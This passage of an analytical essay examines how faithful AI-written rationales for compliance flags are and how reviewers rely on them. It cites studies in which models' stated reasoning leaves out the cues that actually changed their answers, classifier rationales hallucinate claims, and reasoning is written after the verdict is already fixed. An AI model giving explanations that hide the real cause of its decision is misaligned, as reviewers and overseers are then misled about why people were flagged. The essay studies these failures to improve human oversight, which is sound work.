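A faithful rationale should also help someone predict what the system will do in similar cases. The rationale for the analyst's flag suggests that the classifier would let through the same request with "my manager" in it and would still flag the original without its footer. If the score with "my manager" stays near 0.9, both predictions are wrong. This kind of test works even when a rationale doesn't quote anything.

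The best recent evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. A model decided, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its decision. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a second patient whose record differed in at most two details. They did this first without the explanation and then with it. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the measure is

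normalised gain = (*A* with explanation − *A* without) / (1 − *A* without).

If predictors are right 75% of the time without explanations and 83% with them, the gain is 0.08 / 0.25 = 32%, so the explanations remove about a third of the errors.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains of 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar before-and-after test with human users as well as models, and Mayne and colleagues describe its findings as positive too.

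They also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own decision contains some information that another model's explanation lacks. Still, the other model's explanation supplied nearly nine-tenths of the benefit, which is encouraging for firms that use one model to explain another's flags. However, all the models in this test were general-purpose language models, which probably weigh facts in similar ways. A small classifier that reacts to footers works differently, so a firm would need to test its own combination of classifier and explainer.

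Despite the average gains, 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should swerve. It chose to let the car continue straight towards four men, explaining that it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders of the two groups in the scenario, it chose to swerve. Gains also varied by subject, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas like this one. Judging whether someone's conduct broke a rule may be more like the dilemmas. Mayne and colleagues also point out that their models had no incentive to misreport their reasons.

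### Planting a cue

Another approach is to add a cue known to sway the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues made this well known in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they added cues such as an expert's suggested answer or a pattern in which of the options was correct. These cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. In another of their tasks, which Matton and colleagues reused for the bake-sale question, each question included weak evidence about both people, so the models could cite whichever piece suited a stereotyped choice.

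In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models trained to reason at length multiple-choice questions containing six kinds of hints, and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed rationale isn't a sign of an honest one. Models that learned to exploit such hints through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

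Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%.

DeepSeek-R1 appears in several of these studies with very different results, so differences between studies are weak evidence of progress since 2025. Chen and colleagues found that it acknowledged hints 39% of the time, and Young found 75%. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. The wording of the hints differed, and Young's were more explicit. The grading method also affects the results. When the hint was a professor's opinion,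 Young's main grader, which checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, counted 54% of cases as acknowledged. A second method, which accepted any phrase such as "the professor believes", counted 97%. A compliance team would need the stricter standard, because a model can mention a fact in its rationale and still deny that it mattered.

Models acknowledged a hint 79% of the time when it came from a stolen answer key, but only 36% of the time when it was a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The lower rate is worrying for compliance work, where the record often shows that the same system has flagged the user before.

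Young also compared how often the reasoning and the final answer mentioned the hint. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning did so in about 88% of cases and the answer in about 29%. For GPT-OSS-120B, the model on which OpenAI based the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked only for a choice among four options, so a short answer would leave out the hint anyway. Either way, a reviewer who sees only the final answer may miss a cause stated in the reasoning.

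*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports the test that most resembles a flag with a short rationale. Six language models chose the better of two texts and gave a brief reason. The researchers labelled one text as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual answers, GPT-4o chose the first text 30 percentage points more often when it carried the newer date, and its reasons never mentioned the date. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, also without a mention. Two models cited the dates in around half of their reasons on the factual answers, but their choices still shifted by more than 30 points. These are older models and the samples were small (100 pairs per dataset), but the shifts are far too large to be chance.

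A firm could run the same test on its flagging system by adding a line such as "Compliance warned this user last year" to records where past conduct shouldn't count. If it adds the line to 400 borderline records that the system had cleared, the system might now flag 60 of them. Some of these would have been flagged anyway, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same record. If rerunning the 400 original records produces 12 flags, the line probably caused about 48 of the 60. If only 9 of the 60 rationales mention the earlier warning, reviewers will rarely learn that it influenced the flag.

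Hidden-cue tests work only if the cue changes the system's answer. Mayne and colleagues argue that this happens less and less with newer models, so the tests will eventually stop being informative about them. A model that ignores an answer attributed to an invented professor may still be biased by cues that nobody has thought to test. The problem is less pressing for the small, cheap classifiers that do much of the flagging.

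### Classifiers that reason before they flag

Two studies from 2026 suggest that when a classifier writes its reasoning before its verdict, the verdict is largely fixed before the writing begins, so the reasoning may not determine it. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, had such a classifier regenerate its reasoning several times for the same text, and the majority verdict changed for only 5% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found changes in 2.5% of verdicts on text.

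Stable verdicts are weaker evidence than they may seem that the classifier decided beforehand, since two accountants who check the same books separately should also reach the same total. Na's other results are more persuasive. A probe of the classifier's internal activity gave the same confidence that a text was harmful near the start of the reasoning as at the end (0.67). Na also trained the same small model with and without reasoning, and both versions had F1 scores of 81.4.

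A more direct test would alter the reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake, and check whether the verdict changes with it. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Young reports that how much the reasoning affected the answer varied substantially between tasks. Na expects reasoning to matter more for policies with several steps, which fits the earlier finding that extra reasoning helped GPT-5.5 mainly when rules had exceptions. A model's reasoning is probably more faithful when the model needs it to reach a verdict. However, training a model on its stated reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing.

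### Whether the real cause matters to a reviewer

The reviewer has to decide whether the analyst broke the rule on deal information, which depends on what the email contained, whether her brother was allowed to see it and whether she sent it. The footer's effect on a score is irrelevant to that decision. One could therefore argue that a rationale, like a good complaint, only has to state the rule and point to the evidence so that someone can check both. The complainant's motives don't matter, because even a resentful colleague's complaint can be true.

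This objection has some support among researchers. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) argues that faithfulness can't be the only standard for explanations of why a text is toxic. Na doubts that the reasoning drives the verdict but accepts that a readable rationale is valuable for audits. Na suggests using a fast classifier and writing a rationale afterwards only when someone needs one.

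The objection seems right to me for judging a single case, as long as the reviewer checks the justification and decides from the record alone.

 

Stated reasons need checking because they can be false. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that judge posts combining an image and text. They split each rationale into separate claims about the image and had another model verify them. When the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL wrote its rationales directly, 19% to 27% of the claims had no support in the image, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, a more elaborate method raised the accuracy of the verdicts from 66% to 72%, but the share of supported claims fell from 73% to 64%. *RealGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier that writes explanations for auditors, warns that the explanations may mislead and should assist human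 judgment in high-stakes decisions, not replace it.

Even a true justification is weak evidence of a breach if the explainer can find one for almost any flag. Suppose it can match a real quotation to a rule for 90% of breaches and 60% of false alarms. In the earlier queue of 450 breaches and 4,998 false alarms, 405 breaches and about 2,999 false alarms would come with a justification. Only 12% of the flags with a justification would be real breaches, compared with 8% of all flags. A reviewer who trusts a flag because it scored 0.92 also needs to know what caused the score, because a score that comes from a footer deserves almost no weight.

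The objection fails when the question is about the flagging system instead of one person. Bias is the clearest example. Suppose two teams each send 20 messages a year that break the rule on deal information. The classifier has learned to associate one team's jargon with leaks, so it flags 18 of that team's messages and 4 of the other's. Reviewers correctly confirm all 22 from accurate quotations. One team then faces discipline four and a half times as often for the same conduct, and no individual case reveals the disparity. Swapping the jargon between the two teams' messages and rescoring them would reveal the classifier's bias.

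Knowing the real cause of a flag also helps a compliance team predict what the system will miss. The analyst's request would have scored 0.31 if she had pasted the email without its footer. A team that knows this can search unflagged messages without footers for leaks, instead of believing the stated rationale and assuming that the classifier catches leaks to relatives.

Corrections can go wrong for the same reason. If the bank gets too many false alarms, it might rely on the rationales and retrain the classifier on harmless messages to relatives. The false alarms would continue because the messages would still have footers. Removing footers before scoring would stop many of them, but it would also clear the analyst, who may really have leaked something. The bank would also have to train the classifier on leaks without footers, and it would only know to do so if it had tested what caused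 the flags.

A firm can therefore give reviewers a justification to check and give the test results to the people who maintain the classifier. Testing a small classifier takes little extra compute. Scoring ten edited copies of each of the 5,448 flags adds about 54,000 runs to the million already done, an increase of about 5%. With a slower model that reasons about each case, the firm might test only a sample. Where the quoted evidence barely affects the score, the software should label the text "possible justification" rather than "reason for the flag".

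## What experiments show about reviewers and explanations

An explanation can be accurate about why an interaction was flagged and still not help a reviewer decide the case. To find out whether explanations help, researchers give people similar cases with different explanations, or with none, and count their mistakes.

People working with AI have had mixed results in experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 studies. On average, a person with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a similar review that AI agents keep up to date, found a shortfall of 0.35. A pair can fall short by this measure even when the AI helps the person. If a system that is right 90% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the system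 would still have done better by itself.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that combining people with AI improved performance when people were better than the AI alone and worsened it when the AI was better. In the earlier queue of 5,448 flags, the system in effect treats every case as a breach and is right 8% of the time, so a competent reviewer is easily more accurate. A firm with such a queue needs its reviewers, but it still has to find out which explanations improve or worsen their decisions.

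### Tagged evidence and the speed of moderators

Calabrese and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on people who review content for a living. Each of 25 Snapchat moderators judged 2,400 posts for hate speech: 800 with no explanation, 800 with the policy clause, and 800 with tagged evidence spans.

Only the tags made the moderators faster, saving 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average of about 18 seconds. Over 1,000 posts, that is 22 minutes out of five hours. Nine moderators became significantly faster with tags, 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. The three who became slower had all seen the tags in their first batch, when they were probably still getting used to the posts. In a survey afterwards, 15 moderators said they had used the tags consistently, but only two said this of the clauses.

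Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. The explanations came from human annotators, and the researchers deliberately added errors. In each batch, 10% of the posts broke no rule, and another 10% broke a rule but came with a wrong explanation. The moderators did no worse on these posts with explanations than without.

This supports using tagged spans, but it only partly carries over to compliance. Nine out of ten posts were real violations, whereas most of a compliance queue can be false alarms. A moderator can also check a tag against a short post at a glance, but a compliance reviewer can't do that with a record of 60 exchanges. The accuracy figures are also rough, because the "correct" answers came from crowdsourced annotators, who probably knew the policy less well than the moderators did.

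Later studies of model-written explanations have found more harm. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, participants answered correctly only 17.2% of the time, less often than without one. Explanations also made them more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Snapchat's moderators knew their policy well enough to judge a post unaided, which may be why wrong explanations didn't sway them.

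### Evidence with and without a verdict

An explanation usually combines quotations, reasoning, a verdict and perhaps a confidence level. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested these parts separately at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Paid online raters decided whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's chatbot, were factually accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict.

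Overall, 87.7% of the assistant's verdicts were correct, compared with 75.1% of the raters'. Jain and colleagues therefore focused on 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. It was right on only 60.5% of these, and people did better. Ten separate groups, averaging about 72 raters each, worked on such cases. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's output.

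| What the raters saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.)

Of the nine kinds of help, only the search results with quotations significantly improved raters' overall accuracy. Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but they did so much harm when it was wrong that the overall gain over unaided raters was not statistically significant.

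Raters who saw the AI's verdict and confidence level, but no reasoning, did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Showing the verdict alone had no significant effect in those cases. Search results without selected quotations neither helped nor hurt, which suggests that the benefit came from picking out the relevant passages.

Jain and colleagues warned the raters in several places that the assistant could be wrong. They also tried paying raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate for at least 80% accuracy. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on the cases the AI got wrong. For a compliance team, a line under the summary that says "AI can make mistakes" therefore probably won't do much to prevent over-trust.

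### What counts as over-reliance

A rater may make the same mistake as the AI because the case is hard, rather than because they followed the AI. Unaided raters correctly judged 71.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Jain and colleagues therefore define over-reliance as a fall in accuracy below that of unaided raters on cases where the AI is wrong. They define under-reliance as the share of cases that raters get wrong when the AI is right. By this definition, raters under-relied to some extent with every form of help, since no group scored 100% on those cases.

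The researchers acknowledge a limitation in how they sorted cases, which was by whether the AI's final verdict was correct, not by whether its evidence was sound. An assistant can find a good source and draw the wrong conclusion from it, so raters who saw only the quotations may have had good evidence in many of the cases where the verdict was wrong. The 64.0% result therefore doesn't show that people can resist bad evidence. Genuine quotations can also mislead a compliance reviewer if the software leaves out the ones in the user's favour, as it might in the trader's case.

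### What changed as the raters gained practice

Jain and colleagues later ran a third wave with raters from the same pool, who by then had more fact-checking experience. Their unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

Compliance reviewers make similar decisions every day, so they probably resemble the practised raters more than the new ones. However, a practised fact-checker can find a good source with a quick web search, while a compliance reviewer may have to find one passage in several hundred conversations. Quotations may therefore well stay useful for longer when the record is too long to read.

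The assistant was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is far behind current models. A newer assistant would make fewer mistakes, but they might be harder to notice. Raters also took longer per sentence with every form of assistance than with none.

Jain and colleagues also combined the judgments of people and AI by accepting the AI's verdict when its confidence score was high and otherwise taking a majority vote of raters who had seen the quotations. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. They chose the confidence cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones. The method also depends on confidence scores that match the AI's real accuracy, and a classifier's scores often don't.

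### Explanations and different kinds of error

An AI system can make a mistake by using an incorrect fact or by applying a bad rule to correct facts. In *Credit where credit is due*, a study for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of error. They asked 8,860 adults to accept or challenge an algorithm's decisions on five invented credit applications. The algorithm had decided two correctly and wrongly rejected the other three.

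One group saw all the data available to the algorithm, including data it had ignored. A second saw only the features the algorithm had used, with their importance and whether they raised or lowered the chance of approval. A third saw a combination of the two, but only for the features used, and a fourth also saw the exact decision rule. The table shows how many people in the first group spotted each error, and how far the other groups differed from the first in percentage points.

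| Reason for the wrong rejection | All available data | Features used | Combination | Combination plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect data about the applicant | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Too much weight on one feature | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| A relevant feature ignored | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |

Explaining the algorithm's logic made people slightly better at judging decisions based on wrong data, but much worse at judging decisions based on faulty logic. In one case, the algorithm rejected an applicant with an income of £180,000 only because of debt-collection records. Adding the decision rule to the combined explanation cut the share of people who challenged this decision from 71% to 59%. Belton and colleagues suspect that people who see a rule check whether the algorithm followed it and stop asking whether it makes sense. The groups who saw the logic were 4 to 6 points more likely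 to feel confident about challenging a decision, even though their overall accuracy was 3 to 7 points lower.

The exact effect sizes are unlikely to carry over to compliance reviewers, because the participants were consumers, each kind of error appeared in only one scenario, and every group had some explanation. But the mechanism seems relevant. A reviewer who reads "Stock manipulation: 0.91, threshold 0.80" can confirm that 0.91 is above 0.80 and feel that the flag has passed a check. The better results with all available data also support telling reviewers what the system left out.

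In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to compliance: matching conduct to a written rule. EU law requires online platforms to let users report illegal content and give reasons. In the experiment, 450 people in Germany looked through an imitation social media feed and reported illegal posts under provisions based on German criminal law. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none preselected. For each person with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about another.

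| | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

The difference when the AI was right could be chance, but the 28-point difference when it was wrong is far too large for that. Both groups faced the same wrong provision, and the second group saw stronger arguments for it than for the alternatives. The second group apparently benefited from having to choose for themselves.

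Accuracy fell most when the AI wrongly suggested a closely related provision, such as incitement instead of hate speech, and least when its suggestion was legally irrelevant. Reviewers who catch absurd flags may therefore still accept plausible but wrong ones.

Only the choice of provision improved when people saw arguments for and against. The quality of their written reasons did not differ reliably between any of the groups, although the abstract suggests that a single verdict can worsen it. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe measure against the post, compared with 82% of those who saw a single verdict. This difference could be due to chance, but it does not suggest that seeing both sides leads to milder sanctions. Compliance reviewers also have to decide what action to take after a breach, and may need separate guidance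 for that.

Jain and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. One group of raters saw two full write-ups, one arguing that a sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right. The display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and raters may have ignored it. Arguments on both sides probably need to be short to be useful.

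### Security analysts

Security analysts, like compliance reviewers, work through queues of mostly harmless alerts. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported by staff as possible phishing. Of the 167 professional analysts in the trial, 52 worked without the agent and 56 saw its verdict and a brief rationale. The other 59 received the emails in the agent's order, with those it judged malicious first, but didn't know that an agent was involved.

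The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono created some. He reversed its verdict on certain emails and attached a justification taken from a similar email for which the reversed verdict was correct. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails included one threat labeled safe and one safe email labeled malicious.

| The agent's verdict | Analysts' mistakes without the agent | Analysts' mistakes with verdict and rationale |
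|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious, wrongly | 48% | 54% |
| Safe, correctly | 35% | 14% |
| Safe, wrongly | 17% | 46% |

The most worrying result is in the last row, where analysts who saw a wrong "safe" verdict missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who worked alone.

The analysts had good reason to trust the verdict, because Bono had told them that 95% of the agent's "safe" verdicts were correct. Among the 20 emails that the agent marked as safe in each queue, analysts who saw the verdicts raised about four fewer false alarms (19 × 0.21) and missed 0.29 more threats on average, or about 14 false alarms avoided for each additional threat missed. That trade-off might be good for routine phishing but terrible for an account whose user may be planning violence.

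Bono concludes that the analysts didn't simply accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts, since the differences in the first two rows weren't significant. But each analyst saw only one email that the agent had wrongly called malicious, so the margin of error on that comparison is about 19 points either way, too wide to rule out a substantial effect. This is also the most important result for the queue of flags described earlier, where most cases are wrongly flagged.

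The explanations contributed modestly to productivity. Bono estimates that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many threats per minute. He attributes 83% of this gain to letting the agent close the emails it judges safe, unread by analysts, and 17% to its verdicts and explanations. He recommends this arrangement because analysts mostly agree with "safe" verdicts anyway. However, nobody then catches the threats that the agent wrongly clears. Analysts who worked without the agent caught 83% of those threats.

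*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared styles of explanation. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified 16 alerts, each with an AI recommendation. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only a confidence display, 71% with a written rationale of two or three sentences, 78% with a panel showing what would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and a rationale they could choose to open.

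Each figure comes from 96 decisions and could be off by eight to ten points. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, also calls for caution because of the small sample. Everyone saw a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have been better. It suggests contrast cases are worth trying, although analysts found them slow and tiring. Novices sometimes accepted the written rationales without questioning them.

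### Fraud and financial crime

Two experiments with fraud analysts reached different conclusions. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), analysts decided whether to accept payments that a fraud model was unsure about. They saw the payment data alone, the data with the model's risk score, or the data with both the score and an explanation. The score made them faster but much less accurate, and explanations recovered much of the lost accuracy. A follow-up, *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), found that the score improved accuracy and explanations made no difference.

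Both studies found that analysts were fastest with the score alone and slowest with only the data. The follow-up suggests that the share of fraud in the test could affect accuracy, since analysts who expect little fraud may do badly on a sample that is half fraudulent. A compliance team could have the same problem if it tests explanations on equal numbers of breaches and false alarms. The follow-up also used a measure that accounts for the different costs of missed fraud and false alarms, and found that better accuracy didn't necessarily improve that measure.

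More recent work with anti-money-laundering teams has mostly collected opinions. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 professionals rated narrative explanations above lists of features. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators rated AI-written drafts of suspicious-activity reports. Their average scores were 70% for completeness and 61% for time saved, though the 61% is a rating and not a measurement of time.

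In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), three analysts used model-written narratives in their daily work for a month to review accounts suspected of moving criminal money. They said that the narratives reduced mental effort and pointed out warning signs they didn't usually monitor. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% under the old rules to over 89% with an entirely new detection system, but this doesn't measure the effect of the narratives themselves. Belton and colleagues found that confidence can rise while accuracy falls, so favourable ratings are weak evidence that reviewers make better decisions.

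### Legal documents

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging result for long records. A court can issue a default judgment against a defendant who doesn't respond to a lawsuit, but someone should first check that the plaintiff's filings meet the legal requirements. US courts handle millions of these cases a year and often lack the staff to check them properly. The researchers built an assistant that goes through the requirements one at a time and makes a recommendation on each, with quotations and tables from the filings.

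In a test with 66 law students, the largest gains over unaided review came on requirements that involved extensive document searches, where errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The students had more time and resources than court staff usually do, so the benefit in a busy court could be greater.

This task is much like compliance review, because a reader has to search a long file for the facts that satisfy each part of a rule. The main difference is that filings are written to address the legal requirements, whereas people who break a firm's rules rarely set out the elements of the breach. The figures are also for the requirements where the gains were largest, and a less accurate assistant would produce smaller gains.

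### Whether to show the verdict

Showing reviewers a verdict saves time and, when the AI is right, leads to more correct decisions. Participants in Sekwenz and colleagues' study took 32 seconds less with a single verdict, and fraud analysts were fastest with a score. In Jain and colleagues' study, raters who saw reasoning and verdicts made mistakes on 14% of the cases that the AI got right, compared with 21% for raters who saw only quotations. When the AI's verdict is correctly "breach", fewer mistakes mean fewer missed breaches.

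The case against is the damage when the AI is wrong. How these compare depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the share of cases in which it is right, then

reviewers' accuracy = *a* × (accuracy when the AI is right) + (1 − *a*) × (accuracy when the AI is wrong).

Based on the figures in Jain and colleagues' first table, showing reviewers the AI's reasoning and verdict works better than showing quotations alone only if the AI is right in more than about 74% of cases. Based on Sekwenz and colleagues' figures, showing a single verdict works better than showing arguments on both sides only if the AI is right in more than about 86% of cases. Both thresholds are rough estimates, calculated with all mistakes weighted equally. They are consistent with Jain and colleagues' finding that some of the fuller displays did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident.

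The earlier queue's precision of 8% is far below either threshold. Suppose its reviewers behaved like Jain and colleagues' raters. With quotations alone, they would confirm about 357 of the 450 breaches and wrongly confirm about 1,800 of the 4,998 false alarms. With reasoning and verdicts, they would confirm about 387 breaches and 2,750 false alarms. The verdicts would catch 30 more breaches, but about 950 more innocent people would have a breach recorded against them, or about 32 for each extra breach caught. Trained reviewers would surely make fewer mistakes than raters working on deliberately selected hard cases, but even if these estimates are far off, the extra wrongful confirmations would still greatly outnumber the extra breaches caught. A firm might still accept this if the breaches were potential mass shootings and confirming a case led only to a second review.

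Hiding the AI's verdict also has less effect in compliance review than in these experiments. Jain and colleagues' raters didn't know what the AI had concluded, but a reviewer who opens a queue of flagged cases knows that the software has marked each one as a possible breach. The firm can still hide the score and the argument for a breach, but it can't always hide the category, because the reviewer needs to know which rule is at issue.

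*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a security operations centre that gathers evidence from several systems, drafts the report and leaves the decision to the analyst. Its designers divided the work this way after watching analysts do their jobs. Collecting the evidence was repetitive, but the decision depended on local knowledge that the assistant lacked. Compliance decisions often depend on local knowledge too. For example, a reviewer may know that a particular desk runs training courses every March.

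When most flags are false alarms, the experiments support giving reviewers selected quotations for and against a breach, without the AI's verdict. Showing the verdict is easier to justify when the AI is right in nine cases out of ten and mistakes are easy to reverse. A "no breach" verdict needs particular care because Bono's analysts missed far more threats after seeing one, and nobody appeals against a wrongly cleared case. None of these experiments tested compliance reviewers on records of AI use, so a firm would have to measure the thresholds with its own reviewers and a realistic mix of cases.

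## Organising review so that summaries get checked

A reviewer with a short, well-written summary can easily decide a case without opening the record. A team that wants reviewers to check summaries against the record has to build that step into the procedure and budget time for it.

Suppose software flags an advertiser's account that contains 200 exchanges of about 750 words each, and the usage summary cites five of them. At 250 words a minute, each exchange takes three minutes to read. The table gives a sensible order of work, with assumed times for the first two steps.

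| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Read selected quotations for and against a breach, without a verdict | 3 minutes |
| Record a first judgement before seeing the AI's | 1 minute |
| Open the five cited exchanges | 15 minutes |
| Open ten uncited exchanges, chosen at random | 30 minutes |
| If the case is severe or disputed, have a second reviewer repeat these steps without seeing the first decision | 49 minutes |

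Reviewing one account this way takes 49 minutes, whereas reading all 200 exchanges would take ten hours, but the time adds up over a long queue. If all 5,448 flags in the earlier example were cases of this size, the first reviews alone would take about 4,450 hours. A team could let reviewers close a case after the second step if the quotations clearly show a false alarm. If that happened in 80% of cases, the total would fall to about 1,180 hours. Those decisions would depend on the software having picked the right quotations, so the team should put a random sample of the closed cases through the remaining steps.

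A team with a short queue can carry out every review step for every case. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi quotes Anthropic's description of how it monitors its own staff's use of AI. Software filters out common false alarms and summarises the most worrying actions, and researchers read about 50 trajectories a week. At 49 minutes each, that would take one person a working week. By thezvi's reading, the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but, in two cases, also removes most of the true positives.

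### Judging before seeing the AI's verdict

The first step follows from Jain and colleagues' finding that quotations alone helped new raters without causing over-reliance. The second is a cognitive forcing function, a measure that interrupts intuitive judgement and makes people analyse the problem. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to consider an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

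Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people over-relied on an AI significantly less with forcing functions than with simple explanations of its recommendations. However, people tended to trust and like the system less when they performed better with it. Participants with a high "need for cognition", who tend to enjoy effortful thinking, also benefited disproportionately. A team can't assume that all its reviewers enjoy such thinking, and those who most need forcing functions may benefit least from them.

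Later research gives the method only qualified support. According to the 2026 comparison, too much friction can increase mental effort and reduce performance. Jain and colleagues cite 2025 work in which a multi-step workflow could reduce blind trust but might also introduce under-reliance. Recording a first judgement could also lead to under-reliance, because people may be reluctant to abandon a view they have written down.

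Reviewers should therefore be able to answer "can't tell yet" and name the missing fact. For the adviser who mentioned her own WhatsApp, the missing fact might be whether Dan Reeve is a client. Without this option, the procedure would push reviewers to decide on too little evidence.

The reviewer doesn't always need to see the AI's verdict afterwards. Software can compare the two judgements and send disagreements to a second reviewer. The AI's verdict should come from a model that has read the whole case and the policy, because disagreement with the flag alone means very little. If only 8% of flags are right, a good reviewer will disagree with most of them.

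### Making the record easy to check

Over-reliance can be a reasonable response to the effort of checking. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) by varying how obvious an explanation made the AI's mistakes. The explanation that made mistakes most obvious reduced average over-reliance to 0%, lower than with any alternative. Even an incomplete explanation led to less over-reliance than a written one. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers caution that the 0% might not hold with more participants.

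In compliance review, this supports using citations that open the record at the exact passage and highlight the words. Few reviewers will check a citation that opens at the top of a 50,000-token exchange, which takes two and a half hours to read. Paying reviewers for accuracy may not be enough to get them to do that reading, since bonuses didn't prevent over-reliance among the raters in Jain and colleagues' study.

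Citations that are easy to check don't help reviewers notice what a summary leaves out, such as the manager's note in the pension case. The random sample is partly meant to catch these omissions, but it has clear limits.

### Anthropic's routine

Anthropic used the third and fourth steps when it launched computer use, though its reviewers read the usage summary first and opened exchanges only if they agreed that the summary looked worrying. According to Sumers and colleagues, the company then used the reviewers' judgements to measure the precision and recall of its harm tiers and adjusted the summariser's prompt to improve both.

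Reviewers decided each case and tested its summary in the same reading, which saved time. But they saw the model's analysis of potential harm before any of the record. If the analysis swayed them, they agreed with the model more often than independent reviewers would have, and the measured precision was too high.

Suppose the system marks 100 accounts as harmful and 70 of them are. Reviewers who made no mistakes would confirm 70. If persuasive summaries lead them to accept 10 of the 30 false alarms as well, they confirm 80, and the system's precision appears to be 80%. A developer who then tunes the prompt to match those judgements may preserve the errors. To avoid this, a few reviewers could judge some of the accounts from the exchanges alone before opening the summaries.

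### What a random sample can find

Suppose 4 of the advertiser's 200 exchanges are harmful and the summary cites none of them. The reviewer opens ten exchanges at random. If *h* of *N* exchanges are harmful, the chance that a random *n* include at least one is

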